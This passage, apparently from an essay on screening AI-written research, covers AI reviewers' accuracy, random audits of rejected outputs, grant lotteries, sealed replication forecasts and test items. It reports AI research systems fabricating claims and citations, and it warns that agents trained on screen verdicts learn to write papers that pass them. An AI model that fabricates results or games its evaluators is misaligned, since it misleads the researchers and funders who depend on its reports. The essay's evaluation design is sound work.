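Real screens may be less accurate than the one in the example. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer predicted ICLR's decisions with a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 66% for people. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers the reviewer would accept and the share of rejected papers it would reject. The screen in the example has a balanced accuracy of 80%. If it instead passed 69% of good outputs and 31% of the rest, good ones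 would make up only about 10% of the small batch after one screen. Predicting a conference's decisions is also a different task from recognising work worth building on.

In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) ran a real two-stage review of AI-written papers. They gave six research systems the hypotheses and planned experiments from eight prize-winning papers. Automated reviewers accepted 10 of the 37 resulting papers that were long enough to review. Human experts then judged that no system produced reliably publishable work, and reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations. If none of the 37 papers deserved to pass, the automated reviewers wrongly accepted 27% of them, compared with 20% in the example. The research systems mostly ran on models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer agents may write better papers, but the faults in those papers may also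 be harder to spot.

### When the second screen repeats the first one's errors

If the second screen always gives the same result as the first, all 230 outputs go on to the experts. Partial overlap also makes the second screen much less useful. Suppose it repeats the first screen's result on half the outputs and is independent on the rest. It then passes 36 of the 40 good outputs and 114 of the 190 others, so the experts have 150 outputs to read, 24% of them good. With a fully independent second screen, they would have 70 to read, 46% of them good.

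Two AI screens probably overlap more than an AI screen and a human one would. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists assessed individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Criticisms from two AI reviewers matched 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The comparison covers which faults reviewers mention, not whether they approve the same bad papers, but the overlap is a good reason to follow an AI screen with a human one or a different kind of test.

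Human reviewers who read the AI's report first can lose their independence, so the Alignment journal's organisers plan to withhold that report until a reviewer has submitted an opinion. In AAAI's trial, only 13.8% of surveyed reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation, though people don't always notice such influence.

A team can measure how much two screens' mistakes overlap by running both on papers it knows to be flawed. If the second screen passes 20% of all the flawed papers but 60% of those the first screen passed, the two are making many of the same mistakes.

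### A public run of 166 papers

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that wrote 166 AI research papers in 417 hours, including 13 on safety and alignment. An AI evaluator decided which proposals could proceed, but after repeated rejections the system took the best draft available. Another check ended work on a method if its main experiment had failed, and the system could then write up the failure as a negative result.

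Volunteer experts reviewed 140 of the papers, with access to the code, logs and raw data. They used ICLR's scale from 0 to 10, on which 6 is the threshold for acceptance. Sixteen papers (11%) averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with two or three reviewers, two (2%) reached the threshold. Nobody gave any paper more than 6, so a paper with several reviewers needed a 6 from all of them. A funder could therefore estimate the base rate from this run as 2% or 11%, depending on how many reviewers had to approve, and neither figure measures how many results would replicate.

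The base rate also affects the cost of each paper that is good enough. The run cost about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper. If 2% of the papers are good enough, each of those costs about $53,000. The Alignment journal's organisers estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000, although many of those papers would also fail to get into ICLR.

Reviewers flagged integrity problems, such as invented citations or results they could not verify, in 39 of the 140 papers. They flagged such problems in 43.5% of reviews that gave a score of 0 and in 2% of those that gave a 6. The same person scored the paper and checked the logs, and anyone who found a fabricated result would naturally give a low score, so the 2% rate doesn't establish that highly rated papers need little auditing. The figures also don't measure how many fabrications a reader without the logs would have missed.

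Tang and colleagues submitted only a few of the papers to arXiv. Before they did, people checked each paper's facts, citations, safety claims and agreement with the underlying files.

### Reading rejected work at random

A team that follows up only the outputs that pass will never learn what its screens throw away. In the small batch, the first screen discards 770 outputs, including 10 good ones. A random sample of 50 discarded outputs has a 49% chance of containing at least one of the 10. If the team samples five such batches this way, the chance of drawing at least one good output is about 97%.

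One sample can't show that the screen is safe. Even if all 50 sampled outputs are poor, the discarded pile could plausibly contain 40 good ones. The team should combine the results from several batches and look at why the screen rejected each good output they find. If it rejected two because the agent had used an unusual file structure, the team can correct the rule that caused this without waiting for a precise estimate of the error rate.

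Randomly checking the second screen's rejections finds good work faster than checking the first screen's. The second screen rejects 160 outputs, of which eight are good, so 5% of its rejections are mistakes, compared with 1.3% for the first. A random sample of 20 rejections from the second screen would contain one good output on average.

The sampled outputs should go through the same reading, audit and replication as the others, and the reviewers should not know which ones a screen rejected. Otherwise they may look less carefully at work they expect to be bad.

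Funders rarely do this, but Wang describes one case that came close. Money from the 2009 American stimulus law let the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 grants that had missed its usual cutoff. Their citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants that had met the cutoff. The 165 were not a random sample of all rejected applications, so the comparison tests the institute's choice of cutoff but not its reviewers' ability to recognise hopeless proposals.

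### Lotteries for borderline work

When scores can't separate the remaining candidates, a funder can draw lots. Existing schemes usually fund the best proposals automatically, reject the worst and hold a lottery among those in the middle. According to Wang, the Health Research Council of New Zealand awards grants in one of its schemes by ballot after peer review removes weaker applications, and applicants favour the method by about two to one. The British Academy extended its own lottery trial in April 2025 after applicants and award holders became more diverse, according to an announcement cited in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025).

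A small difference in scores can still matter too much if it moves a proposal into or out of the middle group. Suppose a funder has two awards. One proposal is clearly the best and gets the first, and two others enter a lottery for the second. If a reviewer raises a fourth proposal's score by one point, that proposal may join the lottery. Its chance then rises from zero to one in three, while the chances of the other two fall from one in two to one in three. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) reports that in real reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and the Swiss National Science Foundation, changing one score by one point could shift a candidate's chance of selection by more than 0.3. It proposes a lottery in which that chance rises gradually with the score.

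A lottery should be used only to choose among work that reviewers' scores can't separate. In Wang's comparison of selection rules at ICLR, taking the rejected papers with the highest average scores worked better than drawing at random from all the rejected papers. With AI-written work, each laboratory should also get the same number of tickets, however many outputs it produces.

### Time for unconventional work

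A lottery gives unusual work the same chance as everything else in the middle group, which may not be enough if reviewers tend to score it low. At ARPA-E, an American agency for energy research, programme directors choose projects themselves. Wang reports that they favour proposals that divide reviewers or that reviewers call creative, with no significant drop in short-term performance. This is encouraging, but the directors are specialists who consider more than the scores, and short-term performance may not capture the benefits of unusual research.

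The reserve needs a limit because almost any batch contains many outputs with one supporter. In part of one Swiss funding call, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line. A supporter could use the reserved time by naming a specific reason the other reviewers might be wrong and an experiment that would settle whether they are. The team should track these choices separately so it can later compare them with the next outputs on the ordinary list.

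### Scoring sealed forecasts

At the reading stage, each reviewer should record the probability that a result will replicate, in a file that nobody opens until the replication is finished. Sealing the forecasts prevents reviewers from copying one another or revising their forecasts afterwards, and keeps the forecasts from influencing the people who run the replication.

Suppose a reviewer gives three results probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9, and only the first replicates. The reviewer's Brier score, the average squared error, is

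[(0.7 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² + (0.9 − 0)²] / 3 = (0.09 + 0.04 + 0.81) / 3 ≈ 0.31.

Someone who had said one third each time would have scored (0.44 + 0.11 + 0.11) / 3 ≈ 0.22, which is better. The confident mistake on the last result causes most of the difference.

The comparison is a little unfair to the reviewer, because nobody knew beforehand that exactly one result in three would replicate. A team should use the replication rate from earlier batches instead. Three forecasts are also far too few to judge anyone.

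To compare two reviewers, the team should use only questions that both answered, since one may have had easier papers. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compared two forecasting sites this way on 64 shared questions. It then drew 64 questions at random from those, allowing repeats, and calculated the difference between the sites' average scores. Repeating this 100,000 times showed how much the difference depended on which questions were in the set.

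The forecasts should also cover the random sample of rejected outputs, so that wrongly dismissing good work worsens a reviewer's score too.

### Test items and backtests

Replications take time, but a team can test its reviewers sooner by mixing papers of known quality into the ordinary submissions. The good papers can be ones whose results have since replicated, and the flawed ones can be sound papers with a planted error. Reviewers should not be able to tell these papers from the rest.

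The AAAI trial produced SPECS, a set of 783 altered versions of 120 accepted papers. An AI model planted one error in each version, affecting the paper's argument, presentation, evaluations, correctness or significance. The conference's multi-stage reviewing system caught 21 percentage points more of the errors than a single prompt did. Including the unaltered papers in such a test would also show how often reviewers raise false alarms.

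Twenty known-good items are enough to identify a very bad screen but not to choose between two decent ones. If a screen passes 16 of the 20, its true pass rate could be from about 56% to 94%. Planted errors may also be easier to find than the ones agents make, so a screen's success on planted errors probably overstates how well it catches real ones.

In a backtest, the team applies a screen to finished projects, using only information available before the results. If the screen uses an AI model, the projects must have finished after the model's training data ends, which is partly why Gaddipati and colleagues chose papers from 2025. Prize-winning papers like the ones they chose would make a poor backtest on their own, because a screen that passed everything would get a perfect score.

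Automated laboratories have better material for scoring reviewers because they can keep their failed work. Chen and colleagues' agents left a record of both weak and strong methods, and Tang and colleagues published negative results with the supporting files. Later models may train on a public archive, so a team should keep some finished projects private.

### Judgements made years later

Some communities already review old work to judge what was valuable. The forum LessWrong, where researchers publish a lot of alignment work, holds an annual review of posts that are at least about a year old. Users nominate posts, discuss them for four weeks and then vote. A post needs at least one written review to reach the final vote. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and later nominated 671 of them. Of those, 196 received a written review and a positive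 vote total, and the top 50 were selected.

LessWrong also records early votes, called karma. *The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars for 86 Cents* counted 364 posts from 2024 with at least 100 karma. If all 50 selected posts came from that group, about 14% of the group would be selected, compared with about 1% of all posts. The 14% is an upper limit because posts with less karma can also be selected. The forum opened a prediction market for each high-karma post at 14%, and the article's author found it easy to spot overpriced ones. Fundraising appeals, obituaries and April Fools' jokes can get many votes when they appear, but few people will want to honour them later.

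In one earlier round, the correlation between karma and review votes was about 0.36. The Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, reviewed a decade's posts, and *Karma Police* found a correlation of 0.47 between their rankings by karma and by review. The method was rough, because it assigned a rank of 1,000 to any post outside the top 371 by karma, and more than half of the 150 reviewed posts in the comparison fell outside that group. Early votes clearly contain some information, but a reader who relied on them would have missed most of the reviewed posts. The correlations may exaggerate how well karma predicts value, since many of the same people vote both times and are more likely to have read the popular posts.

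Academic conferences wait longer. Computational Complexity (2025), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that one logic conference gives its test-of-time award to papers from 20 years earlier, while the theory conference STOC's awards go to papers 10, 20 or 30 years old. FOCS, another theory conference, used the same intervals for its 2024 awards. These awards come far too late to help anyone choose alignment research now, but they could provide outcomes for testing old reviews.

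Conferences award best-paper prizes before a paper's impact is known, so we can test whether the prizes predict citations. Wainer, Eckmann and Rocha (2015), in *Peer-Selected “Best Papers”*, studied prizes that computer science conferences awarded before publication. A prize-winning paper had more citations than a random paper from the same conference 72% of the time in one dataset and 78% in another. About half the winners were among the 10% most cited papers. Winning may itself attract readers and so increase citations. Wainer and colleagues found no significant change in the winners' advantage between older and newer papers, but that doesn't rule out an immediate boost. An earlier study found no difference in citations between winners, nominees and other papers, according to the Community Data Science Collective's *Awards and citations at computing conferences*.

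Wainer's result is compatible with the finding that two NeurIPS committees agreed on only three of their top papers. A committee can pick papers that are usually better than average and still miss most of the best ones.

### One batch's reading time

For the batch of 1,000 outputs, a team that is still learning how well its screens work might divide its expert readings like this:

| Group | Readings |
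|---|---|
| Outputs that passed both screens | 70 |
| Random rejections from the first screen | 50 |
| Random rejections from the second screen | 20 |
| Unconventional work with a named supporter | 10 |
| Test items | 20 |

At $600 each, the 170 readings cost $102,000, compared with $42,000 for the 70 alone. The extra $60,000 is hard to justify for a single batch, but reasonable for a team that expects to process dozens of batches with the same screens. After several batches, the team can cut the random readings if they rarely turn up good work, and move a reviewer whose forecasts are no better than the base rate to auditing code.

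The team should keep some random readings and test items, because the 80% and 20% it measured on last year's outputs may no longer hold. A new version of the agent may make different mistakes, and an agent trained on the screens' verdicts will learn to write papers that pass them.
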